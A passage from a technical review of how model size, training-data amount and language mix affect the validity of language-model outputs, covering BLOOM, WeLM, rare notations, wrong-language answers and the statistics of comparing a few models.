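A model that covers many languages needs a large vocabulary, and each entry uses parameters. BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,680 entries. In the smallest version, each entry needs a row of 1,024 numbers, for a total of 257 million parameters, or 46 percent of the model's 559 million. By the same calculation, the share is 15 percent in the 7.1-billion-parameter version and 2 percent in the largest. A small multilingual model therefore has much less capacity for everything else than its parameter count suggests.

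### BLOOM and GPT-NeoX

On HumanEval, BLOOM did no better at the first attempt than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX and the smaller GPT-Neo and GPT-J models on the Pile, a corpus of English text with about 13 percent code, compared with about 11 percent in BLOOM's corpus. The table, from Le Scao and colleagues, pairs each BLOOM model with the closest EleutherAI model. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's programs passes the tests.

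| Model | Solved in 1 try | Solved in 10 tries | Solved in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 7.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 4.8% | 7.5% | 16.3% |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 6.5% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 7.7% | 17.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 15.5% | 32.2% | 55.5% |
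| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 15.4% | 25.6% | 41.2% |

With 100 tries per model, the largest BLOOM model solved many more problems than GPT-NeoX, which succeeded more often on the smaller set it solved. Different sampling settings could explain part of this, since the results for EleutherAI's models, including GPT-NeoX, come from earlier papers and a higher temperature helps when there are many tries.

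The tie at the first attempt may have occurred because BLOOM's training text was spread over too many languages, or because there was too little of it for the model's size. BLOOM had 2.1 training tokens per parameter. GPT-NeoX was trained on roughly 470 billion tokens, or about 23 per parameter, which is close to the rule of thumb of 20. Hoffmann and colleagues published their results while BLOOM was in training, and BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text. BLOOM would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens in total to reach 20 per parameter.

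The corrected scaling law gives a rough idea of how much each explanation could matter. If all training text were equally useful, the predicted loss would be 2.00 for BLOOM and 2.06 for GPT-NeoX. If only English and code helped with HumanEval, only 41 percent of BLOOM's training text, or 150 billion tokens, would be useful, and its predicted loss would rise to 2.05. The tie between the two models is therefore roughly what the formula predicts if the other languages contributed nothing.

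Even on that pessimistic assumption, too little training hurt BLOOM more than its language mix did. Replacing all the other languages with English and code would have given BLOOM 2.4 times as much useful text and lowered its predicted loss by about 0.05. Keeping the mix but training on 20 tokens per parameter would have given it nearly ten times as much useful text and lowered the predicted loss by about 0.10.

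The smaller BLOOM models support this view. BigScience trained them on 341 billion tokens each, so even the 7.1-billion-parameter version had 48 tokens per parameter. They had enough text for their size and were roughly level with the EleutherAI models, although the 7.1-billion-parameter version was clearly behind GPT-J at the first attempt. The largest BLOOM model had the most disappointing result for its size, and it was the only one short of training text. If competition between languages were the main problem, the smallest models should have been affected most.

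The amount of code in training can matter more than a very large difference in model size. OpenAI's Codex models are GPT models with further training on code, and the one with 679 million parameters solved 16.2 percent of the problems on the first attempt, slightly more than the largest BLOOM model, which has 260 times as many parameters. With 100 attempts per problem, however, BLOOM solved 55.5 percent and the Codex model 41.0 percent. Later training can also shift the mix away from code. After BigScience tuned BLOOM on language tasks that included little code writing, its first-attempt score fell from 15.5 to 12.1 percent.

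All of these scores measure correctness, so the comparison can't show whether BLOOM's mix made its code less valid.

Dakle, Rallabandi and Raghavan (2022), in *Understanding BLOOM*, fine-tuned two small versions of BLOOM on nine English language tests and found that the one with 560 million parameters did about as well as the one with 1.7 billion, or better. This is weak evidence that size hardly matters for multilingual models, because they trained the larger model with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 25 times lower, and it may have learned less from the same examples. BLOOM's HumanEval scores, which involved no fine-tuning, rose at every step in size.

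### Experiments that changed the mix

In *WeLM*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2022) varied the language mix while keeping the model size fixed at 10 billion parameters. They trained three models with the same architecture on corpora that were 1, 13 and 25 percent English and otherwise Chinese. In a training run of 300 billion tokens, those shares correspond to 3, 39 and 75 billion tokens of English.

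The model trained on 13 percent English translated best from English to Chinese. The 1 percent model improved fastest at first but ended up worst. Su and colleagues think the 25 percent model fell behind because it had seen too little Chinese to write it fluently. The 13 percent model also beat the 1 percent model on a set of Chinese tests, even though it had seen less Chinese. They attribute this to the English words that often appear in Chinese text. On English tests, models trained on more English always did better.

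These results suggest that a moderate amount of a second language can help with the first, but they concern accuracy rather than validity. For classification tasks, Su and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the permitted labels and took the most probable one, so the model could not give an invalid answer. They also trained only one model for each mix.

In one comparison in the same paper, the language mix mattered more than model size. XGLM is a 7.5-billion-parameter model whose corpus was balanced over 30 languages. With one worked example in the prompt, a 1.3-billion-parameter WeLM model scored 19.2 BLEU when translating from English to Chinese, while XGLM scored 11.1. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. From Chinese to English, XGLM scored 14.4, and even the 10-billion-parameter WeLM scored only 11.5. The models differ in other ways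 too, but the reversal between directions is hard to explain by size.

Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, compared specialist and generalist models with 125 million, 672 million, 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each specialist was trained on 210 billion tokens of a single language, either Python, Java or JavaScript. Each generalist was trained on 210 billion tokens of each of the three languages, or 630 billion in total. They converted existing Python problems, including those by Austin and colleagues, into more than ten languages and ran the models' programs against tests.

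At the two smaller sizes, the specialists sometimes did better, for example in Python. At 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, the generalists did at least as well as the best specialist in every language, although the scores for Python were nearly identical. One would expect this pattern if languages compete for capacity in small models and help each other in larger ones.

Adding text in other languages, while keeping the amount in the first language the same, often helped the larger models, but not on every test. On a set of mathematical word problems in Python, the 13-billion-parameter specialist solved 20.2 percent within 100 tries, while the generalist solved 13.4 percent. The generalists had three times as much training text overall, so the experiment does not show that a mixed corpus is better than a single-language corpus of the same length.

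Athiwaratkun and colleagues attribute the transfer to what they call spillover. Python files for websites often contain pieces of JavaScript inside text strings, so a model trained only on Python still sees some JavaScript. Java files contain little Python. Consistent with this, the models trained only on Python could write some Java, while those trained only on Java solved almost no Python problems. A language's share of a corpus, counted by file type, can therefore understate how much of that language a model has seen.

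The generalists also had a higher loss than the specialists on new text in each of the three training languages, although they solved as many problems or more. A developer who chose by loss alone would therefore have picked a specialist.

One part of the study separates the ability to write a notation from the ability to solve a problem. For the mathematical problems, the researchers showed the generalists either a Python solution to translate or only four solved examples of other problems. The table shows the share of problems they solved within 100 tries.

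| Parameters | Java, solution shown | JavaScript, solution shown | Java, examples only | JavaScript, examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 672 million | 91.7% | 94.2% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 13 billion | 96.3% | 98.1% | 26.2% | 25.0% |

A nineteenfold increase in model size raised the score by about four points when the model only had to express a given solution in valid Java or JavaScript, but almost doubled it when the model had to find the solution itself. A model with 672 million parameters was large enough to write simple code in a language with 210 billion training tokens, though the programs were short and mostly arithmetic, and 100 tries is generous.

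### Answers in the wrong language

A multilingual model can understand a request and still answer in the wrong language. Whether this makes the output invalid depends on the schema. For example, if a weather service accepts only `celsius` or `fahrenheit` in the field `unit`, a model that receives the question in Spanish and writes `centígrados` produces output that parses but fails the schema check. Constrained decoding would prevent this error. But schemas usually allow any string in a description field, so neither constrained decoding nor validation would catch a description written in English for a user who needed Spanish.

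Bawden and Yvon measured how often this happens by running a language detector on BLOOM's translations. The table shows the share of translations that were not in the requested language, for prompts with no worked example and for prompts with one.

| Requested language | Share of BLOOM's corpus | Original text | Wrong language, no example | Wrong language, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | French | 1.6% | 0.8% |
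| English | 30% | Hindi | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| French | 12.9% | English | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Hindi | 0.7% | English | 20.3% | 3.0% |

The error rate rose as the requested language's share of the corpus fell, but three languages are too few to establish a rule. When asked for Hindi without a worked example, BLOOM failed 509 times, and 476 of those outputs were in English, so it had mostly stayed in the language of the original text. One worked example removed most of the errors, so BLOOM could evidently write Hindi far more often than it did without one.

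BLOOM also often gave a good English translation of a French sentence and then continued with Spanish, German and Italian versions until it reached the length limit. Bawden and Yvon wrote a simple rule that removed everything after the first translation from the output. On one Hindi-to-English test, this raised the BLEU score from 3.4 to 30.2. A program that expects a single JSON record would have the same problem if a model added text after the closing brace.

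Tuning largely removed the problem in mT0-XXL, which had further training on tasks in many languages. It scored 60.1 on French-to-English translation without an example, and the rule that cut off extra text made almost no difference. BLOOM scored 2.7 before the cut and 40.3 after it. Current models have had much more instruction tuning than BLOOM, so they should make these mistakes less often. The 2022 and 2023 results are best read as evidence of what a model learns from next-token prediction on a mixed corpus alone.

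Su and colleagues found that uncertainty about the output language can hide the effect of model size. They gave WeLM a Chinese passage and an English question and asked for an answer in Chinese. The scores in the table measure overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

| WeLM size | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 7.2 | 30.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.5 | 36.7 |
| 10 billion | 9.3 | 42.1 |

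Without an example, all three models did badly, and the largest was only two points ahead of the smallest. With one example, the gap grew to 12 points. The researchers say the models had trouble identifying which language to use, although an example also shows how long an answer should be. Adding the example to the smallest model's prompt helped far more than making the model nearly eight times larger.

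Models can mix up programming languages in the same way. The first line of a Ruby function can look much like Python, and the models trained by Athiwaratkun and colleagues sometimes continued in Python, which a Ruby interpreter rejects. Adding three correct functions to the prompt substantially reduced compilation, parsing and syntax errors in languages outside the training set, but had little effect on such errors in Python, Java and JavaScript. Some errors that seem to show that a model hasn't learned a notation therefore come from confusing it with another.

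A small change in training data can introduce wrong-language output into a model that had little of it before. In *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) continued training three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on new text, testing 36 configurations. Some used ordinary documents in several languages, and others used pairs of translated sentences, with each sentence labelled with the name of its language. Half also included code.

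After training on sentence pairs, models often gave the requested translation and then added text in another language. One Chinese translation was followed by a label and several lines of Marathi. For languages with plenty of text, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 7.5 BLEU after training on sentence pairs and 25.5 after training on ordinary documents. Each version was trained on only about 100 million new tokens, in two passes, compared with about 15 trillion in its original training.

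Li and colleagues suspect that the layout of the pairs caused the problem. A model trained on a corpus in which every sentence is followed by a label and a translation learns to continue with another label and translation. If they are right, the problem came from the format of the multilingual text rather than the share of each language.

The researchers also tested the same models on sorting news topics into seven categories. They ranked the probabilities of the seven permitted answers, so stray text could not affect the score. For languages with little text, training on sentence pairs raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 56.9 to 62.9 percent, while training on ordinary documents lowered it to 52.0 percent. The sentence pairs had improved the model's understanding of these languages but made its free output less usable, so choosing training data for a translation program by classification scores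 alone would have led to the wrong choice. Adding code had a similar but milder effect, with better classification and slightly worse translations.

### Rare notations

Many structured tasks use notations that are far less common than Python or JSON, such as languages for describing circuits, laboratory workflows or robot behaviour. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 of these domain-specific languages. Each language had a syntax check, such as a parser or compiler, and a task check, such as running a simulation, comparing query results or verifying a proof. The prompts contained no examples.

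On average, 31.4 percent of outputs passed the syntax check and 11.6 percent passed the task check. To compare the influence of notation and model, the researchers fitted

$$y_{d,m} = \mu + \alpha_d + \beta_m + \varepsilon_{d,m}$$

where y is the pass rate of model m on notation d, μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the notation, β is the effect of the model, and ε is whatever remains. The table shows how much of the variation in pass rates each part accounts for.

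| Check | Notation | Model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 64.5% | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| Task | 77.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |

The notation mattered much more than the model, even for syntax, but size also mattered. Variation between notations is large partly because Zhou and colleagues chose very different ones, and on three of them every model scored zero on the task check, so those three could not show a difference between models. Averaged over all 18 notations, the share of Qwen3's outputs that passed the task check rose from 5.0 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.6 percent at 8 billion and 12.8 percent at 32 billion, calculated from the published scores. Extra parameters helped most where the models already had some command of the notation. On Verilog, a widely used language for digital circuits, the same three models scored 16.0, 27.6 and 51.3 percent.

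Zhou and colleagues left out the leading closed models because of cost and reproducibility concerns, so the low pass rates do not describe the best current systems. They also did not measure how much of each notation the models had seen in training. Newer notations tended to score lower, which is consistent with a shortage of training text, but the estimate of this relationship is very uncertain. The strongest predictor of task score they found was how much specialised knowledge a notation requires (correlation −0.51).

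Almost no output in OpenQASM 3, a language for quantum circuits, passed the syntax check. Outputs in the notation for robot behaviour often passed it, because that notation is a form of XML, a very common format, but only 0.7 percent of them then described the right behaviour. Outputs in a rare notation built on a common one can therefore have a high rate of validity even though almost none are correct.

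A large amount of similar text can make output less valid. Models asked for version 2 of SysML, a language for describing engineering systems, often wrote fragments in the style of version 1. Models writing OpenQASM 3 programs likewise mixed in syntax from earlier versions. Older versions have had more time to accumulate examples, so a model may have learned them better than the version the user needs. A larger model would not obviously help, since the same training text would still contain more of the old version than of the new one.

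For five of the harder notations, Zhou and colleagues added retrieved documentation and examples to the prompt, then let the model repair its output using feedback from the checks. Together these steps raised the syntax pass rate by 34.3 percentage points and the task pass rate by 16.3. Larger models gained more, with a correlation of 0.76 between the gain and the logarithm of the parameter count. Retrieval can make up for gaps in the training corpus, but small models seem less able to use it.

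Models can differ sharply on a rare notation like Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems such as heating and cooling equipment. In *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models*, Wan, Lu and colleagues (2025) first asked for simple logic blocks, such as one that outputs "true" only if all its inputs are true. With no examples in the prompt, every attempt by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and by GPT-4o failed to compile, while every attempt by Claude Sonnet 4 compiled. But on "Switch", a less common block, Claude's success rate varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

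OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes or training corpora of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the result can't be attributed to either size or training data. Claude may have been trained on more Modelica, or it may have been better at using what it was trained on.

The researchers then asked for five larger modules, such as one that controls the speed of a cooling-tower fan. The table shows how many passed when the prompt contained no examples.

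| Model | Valid syntax | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Wan and colleagues write that the two OpenAI models "failed entirely" at this stage, but their detailed results show mostly valid syntax for both. Oddly, GPT-4o also wrote valid syntax for three complex modules after failing on every simple block. With so few attempts, the study is better evidence of the gap between valid and working code than of how the models rank.

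Wan and colleagues continued with Claude alone and gave it the names of the blocks in a standard library for building controls. An automatic loop sent compiler and simulation errors back to the model for correction. Of 30 modules produced this way, 25 passed review by human experts. Some controllers moved a valve or damper in the wrong direction, an error that a compiler would not detect. Claude also mixed block names from versions 9 and 10 of the library, much as the models in *DSL-Bench* mixed versions of SysML. Wan and colleagues recommend stating the exact version in the prompt and compiling every draft against it.

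## What a comparison of a few models can and cannot show

Many of the comparisons that people cite for or against larger models involve only three to six sizes. With so few models, chance alone can easily make validity rise in exact order of size, even though the result looks convincing.

### How often chance puts models in order

If size has no relation to validity and no two models tie, three models can be ranked by validity in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equally likely orders. Validity rises with each increase in size in one of these orders and falls with each increase in another. A researcher would therefore see a consistent rise one time in six, and a consistent trend in either direction one time in three.

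A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5 percent. The table gives p-values for a two-sided rank test, which treats rises and falls alike.

| Models | Possible orders | p-value, perfect order | p-value, one neighbouring pair swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
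| 3 | 6 | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 24 | 8.3% | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Four models cannot reach the 5 percent level even in perfect order. With five, only perfect order does.

Reporting many measures makes a chance trend more likely. If a study of three sizes reports ten unrelated measures and size affects none of them, the probability that at least one rises with each increase in size is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84 percent. Gruver and colleagues reported about that many measures for their three sizes of Llama 2. Their measures are related to one another, so the 84 percent does not apply exactly, but a consistent rise on one or two of them is weak evidence that size matters.

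### The error on each score

The scores themselves are also uncertain, because a different set of prompts would have given different ones. Suppose one model produces 95 valid outputs out of 100 and another produces 90. The standard test divides the difference by its expected random variation:

$$z = \frac{0.95-0.90}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.925 \times 0.075/100}} \approx 1.34$$

Here 0.925 is the average of the two rates. The p-value is about 0.18, so if the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance almost one time in five. The result also does not show that the models are equally good. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so one model could still be much better. A researcher needs about 430 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 95 and 90 percent. *evalci*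 (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that giving both models the same prompts can make a difference between them easier to detect. Suppose one model succeeds on 95 of 100 prompts and the other on 90. If the better model's five failures are all among the other's ten, the models disagree on only five prompts, and the better model wins all five. A split that uneven would occur by chance 6 percent of the time. If the failures do not overlap, the models disagree on 15 prompts and the better model wins 10 of them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 30 percent of the time. Readers can't tell which case occurred if a paper publishes only the totals.

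The usual formula for standard error is misleading for scores near 100 percent. It gives an error of zero when a model scores 100 out of 100, although a model that fails 3 percent of the time would get a perfect score about one time in 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Related prompts also make results less certain than they appear. A model that misreads a schema may fail on all ten documents that share it, so those documents are not ten independent tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40 to 60 percent too small.

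Large benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that some pairs of models will appear to differ by chance. A comparison of 22 models contains 231 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, tests at the 5 percent level would still find a difference in about 12 pairs on average. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each difference, but they have to count every pair they could have reported, including the ones they left out.

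### More prompts do not add models

A larger set of prompts makes each model's score more precise, but it leaves the number of models unchanged. The score of model i can be written as

$$y_i = a + b\,\log N_i + u_i + e_i$$

where b is the effect of size, $u_i$ is everything else that makes this model better or worse than its size suggests, and $e_i$ is the error from having a limited set of prompts. More prompts shrink only $e_i$.

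Suppose that $u_i$ has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and that validity is around 90 percent. With 100 prompts, $e_i$ has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the combined standard deviation is 5.8. With 10,000 prompts, the standard deviation of $e_i$ falls to 0.3 points, but the combined figure is still 5.0. Running a hundred times as many prompts removes only about a seventh of the uncertainty about the effect of size. In practice, $u_i$ can easily be this large. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 have the same number of parameters, but their accuracy in Singh and colleagues' benchmark differed by 7.4 points.

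### What else differs between the models

Adding models to a study averages out the part of $u_i$ that is unrelated to size. But some differences between models are correlated with size, and these bias the estimate of $b$ however many models the study includes. The table lists the main ones and the direction in which each usually biases the estimate.

| Difference | Common pattern | Effect on the apparent benefit of size |
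|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | The maker trains its larger models on more text | Exaggerates it |
| Release date | A study compares new small models with old large ones | Hides it |
| Corpus | The small model specialises in code or another notation | Hides it |
| Instruction tuning | The maker tunes its largest model most carefully | Exaggerates it for validity, can reverse it for realism |
| Distillation | The small model learns from a large model's outputs | Hides it |
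| Quantisation (rounding weights to save memory) | Researchers round only the largest model | Hides it |
| Active parameters | A chart places mixture-of-experts models by total size | Hides it |
| Output length limits | The limit cuts off whichever model writes more | Either |
| Prompt fit | The prompt contains something that confuses small models | Exaggerates it |
| Undisclosed size | Researchers rank models by price instead | Exaggerates it, if better models cost more |

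Most of these factors can also bias a comparison in the opposite direction. For example, comparing an old small model with a new large one, as the bracket experiment does with GPT-2 and Gemma, exaggerates the benefit of size.

Under the corrected scaling law, a model with 70 billion parameters has a predicted loss 0.092 lower than one with 8 billion when both train on 1.4 trillion tokens. If the smaller model trains on 15 trillion tokens instead, the gap shrinks to 0.049. In that case, a comparison that ignored training tokens would understate the benefit of size by almost half.

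For mixture-of-experts models, the better measure of size may depend on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many obscure facts models can recall. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that total parameters explained 79 percent of the variation among mixture-of-experts models, while active parameters explained 51 percent. They add that the active counts lie in a narrow range, which makes that measure look like a worse predictor than it is. Recalling facts is also quite different from closing brackets, so total parameters may not be the better predictor of validity.

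Estimates of undisclosed model sizes are uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* used fact recall to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence corrected the scoring, removed ambiguous questions and got about 1.5 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They see the change as a sign that the method is unreliable, and they don't put much trust in their own estimate either.

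### Size and score in one benchmark

*LLMStructBench* tests enough models to compare the trend in score with size across model families with the trend within them. It ranks models by a composite score, which averages a document score and a score for individual keys and values. The key-and-value score varies only from 0.89 to 0.96, so the ranking depends mostly on the document score, which reflects how many records are entirely correct. The paper reports no strict relationship between size and score, but it gives no correlation. The figures below are a new calculation from its published leaderboard, which covers the runs where the schema was given only in the prompt.

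Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's rank by size and its rank by score. From smallest to largest, the six DeepSeek-R1 models rank 1, 4, 3, 5, 2 and 6 by score. The differences are 0, 2, 0, 1, −3 and 0, and their squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/210 = 0.60. The other figures use a version of the formula that allows for ties.

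| Models | Number | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open-weight models | 22 | 0.70 | under 0.001 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The perfect correlation in the Gemma family is the weakest evidence in the table. The correlations in all three families have the same direction, but none is convincing alone. The very low p-value for all 22 models overstates the evidence because its calculation treats the models as independent, when they come from only five families.

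The overall correlation changes little when individual models are added or removed. Leaving out two 3.8-billion-parameter Phi models, which did very badly because they could not handle this style of prompt, lowers it only from 0.70 to 0.67. Adding GPT-4o raises it to 0.73. The leaderboard lists a guess of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4o and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives 720 billion, but it is the largest model either way, and a rank correlation uses only the order. The range of sizes matters far more, as it did for the document score alone. Among models with at least 12 billion parameters, the correlation is only 0.2.

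### Luck in training

Two models can differ even if their makers trained them the same way, because training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the seed matters, using five sizes of Pythia model from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size was trained nine more times with new seeds, making 50 runs including the originals.

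On four of the eight multiple-choice tests, larger models did better regardless of the seed, and runs of the same size had similar accuracy. On the other four, which were harder, no size did better than guessing. Runs were generally stable, except for two of the ten at 410 million parameters, in which the loss suddenly jumped during training and accuracy dropped. If a developer had trained only one model of that size and it had been one of these two runs, a comparison would have understated the benefit of going from 160 million to 410 million parameters.

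Runs with similar totals also differed on many individual answers. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular answers, two runs with that κ would choose the same answer about 63 percent of the time. Two runs with the same validity rate might likewise fail on quite different prompts.

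Evidence on how much larger models vary between seeds is mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and the average score ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5 percent. But the measured effect of a change in training on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of about 0.5 points at 1.34 billion parameters and less than 0.1 at 3.33 billion, though three seeds give only a rough estimate. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs at 1.3 billion parameters. These differences persisted when the order of the text stayed the same and only the starting weights changed.

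Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 items. Results varied between runs by about twice the sampling error expected for a test of that size, and adding test items would not have reduced this variation.

These studies measured accuracy rather than validity. Format may be less stable than accuracy, as the split among the small models in Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs suggests.

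Few researchers can afford to repeat large training runs. *ReScraper* (2026) used five seeds only for its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice. It is cheaper to test several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved near the end of one training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters for *Signal and Noise* (2025) and found that tests whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also had scores that varied more between seeds. Across tests, checkpoint noise explained 82 percent of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86 percent of the variation in noise from data order. If a developer releases its checkpoints, others can therefore estimate the role of luck without training any models.

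Heineman and colleagues also studied when small experiments predict larger ones. They divided the spread of scores between models by the noise within a run. The higher a test's ratio, the more often it ranked training corpora in the same order at small model sizes as at 1 billion parameters (correlation 0.79). When validity is near its maximum, this ratio would be low, because all the models score almost the same and small random changes determine their order.

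### Trends that change with the test

Even a clean trend in one study may not appear in the next. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. On 18 of them (39 percent), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

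Two research groups tested models on ten of the same tasks, but their results did not always agree. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's results rose and fell as scale increased, while the other's rose steadily. The groups had set up the test differently, for example in the number of answer choices. On another test, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The structured-output benchmarks that leave out small models have the same problem.

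Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can determine which training corpus seems better. This matters less if all the models learned from the same corpus. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and others in which loss predicted ability well across sizes, architectures and tokenisers, as long as the training data stayed the same. None of the 46 tasks tests schema validity, so the 39 percent is not an estimate for structured outputs, but it is a reason to confirm a trend on the task in question before relying on it.

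### Pooling many families

A researcher can compare more models by combining families, if the analysis accounts for differences between the families. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this with 77 base models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They note that most families have only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions.

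They began with scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and code, and looked for a few underlying abilities that could account for them. Three were enough to explain about 97 percent of the variation, and the first alone explained nearly 80 percent. They then related these abilities, S, to the computation C used in training:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad C \approx 6ND$$

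The constants θ and ν differ for each family f, so one family can get more ability from the same computation than another. Within families, the main ability closely followed a straight line, with an R² above 0.9. The researchers could predict performance on more complex tasks from these abilities, and they estimate that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough for this.

This is good evidence that scale has a regular effect within a family, but C combines parameters and training tokens. If all members of a family train on the same number of tokens, C rises only because N does, but if larger members also train on more text, the line reflects the effects of both model size and training data.

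Later work tries to separate them. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes a follow-up by Polo and others that predicts the scores of models nobody has trained yet. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticise the approach of Ruan and colleagues for fitting so many separate constants that it predicts poorly. They give each model in family l the ability

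$$\theta_i = \alpha_l + \beta^{\mathsf T} x_i$$

where x contains the model's size and training tokens, β is their effect in all families, and α is the family's own advantage or disadvantage. They applied it to hundreds of models on 12 benchmarks and concluded that a single curve for all families is inadequate.

The formula also implies that a study of size needs more than one model from at least some families, because otherwise the data can't distinguish α from β. Even hundreds of models can't separate the two parts of β if every maker increases parameters and tokens in the same proportion.

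### The falling size needed for a given score

Release date deserves particular attention because small models have improved so quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this by comparing each model with a series of reference models that they trained in a standard way. A model's effective size, $\hat N$, is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to get the same score. Its capability density is

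$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{N}$$

A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in 2025 covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, which came out four months earlier.

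At that rate, the best model of one year would match a model about 11 times its size from the year before. A comparison between a new 7-billion-parameter model and a year-old 70-billion-parameter model could therefore show no benefit from size, even though each maker would have got better results from a larger model.

There are good reasons not to apply the 3.5-month figure mechanically. The law describes the best model at each date, not the typical one. The reference models have at most 0.8 billion parameters, so effective sizes in the billions are extrapolations. Benjamin and Lawrence object that the analysis leaves out obvious confounds, including the possibility that makers now train small models with more computation. If so, part of the trend comes from training on more tokens per parameter.

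The trend also differs between abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no improvement over time in fact recall at a fixed size, across 100 open models released from September 2023 to June 2026. The five benchmarks behind the density measure cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they don't show how fast schema validity improves. Writing valid JSON depends on a few rules rather than many stored facts, so one would expect models of a fixed size to get better at it over time, though a newer model is not always better. In *SO-Bench*, the Qwen3-VL model had lower validity than the Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size.

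### When a few models are enough

A company choosing between two models does not need to know why one produces more valid records. The effects of training tokens, tuning and distillation come with the model it would be using, so they are part of what it wants to measure. It can choose better by testing both models on several hundred of its own prompts, with the same settings as in its product, than by relying on a general law about size.

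A company that tests two models can learn which one does better, but the result applies only to those two. The company can't infer from it whether the next, larger version will be better, and a change of prompt or decoding software could reverse the result. If the company tests many models and picks the winner, the winning score is partly luck. Testing the winner again on new prompts would correct for that.

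Results from a few models can also refute a sweeping claim. If one small model reliably produces valid records for a task, the task does not need a large model. More parameters do not always help if validity falls with size in even one well-measured family, as it does for Qwen3-VL in *SO-Bench*. Neither result shows the average effect of size on validity.

### A study that could isolate size

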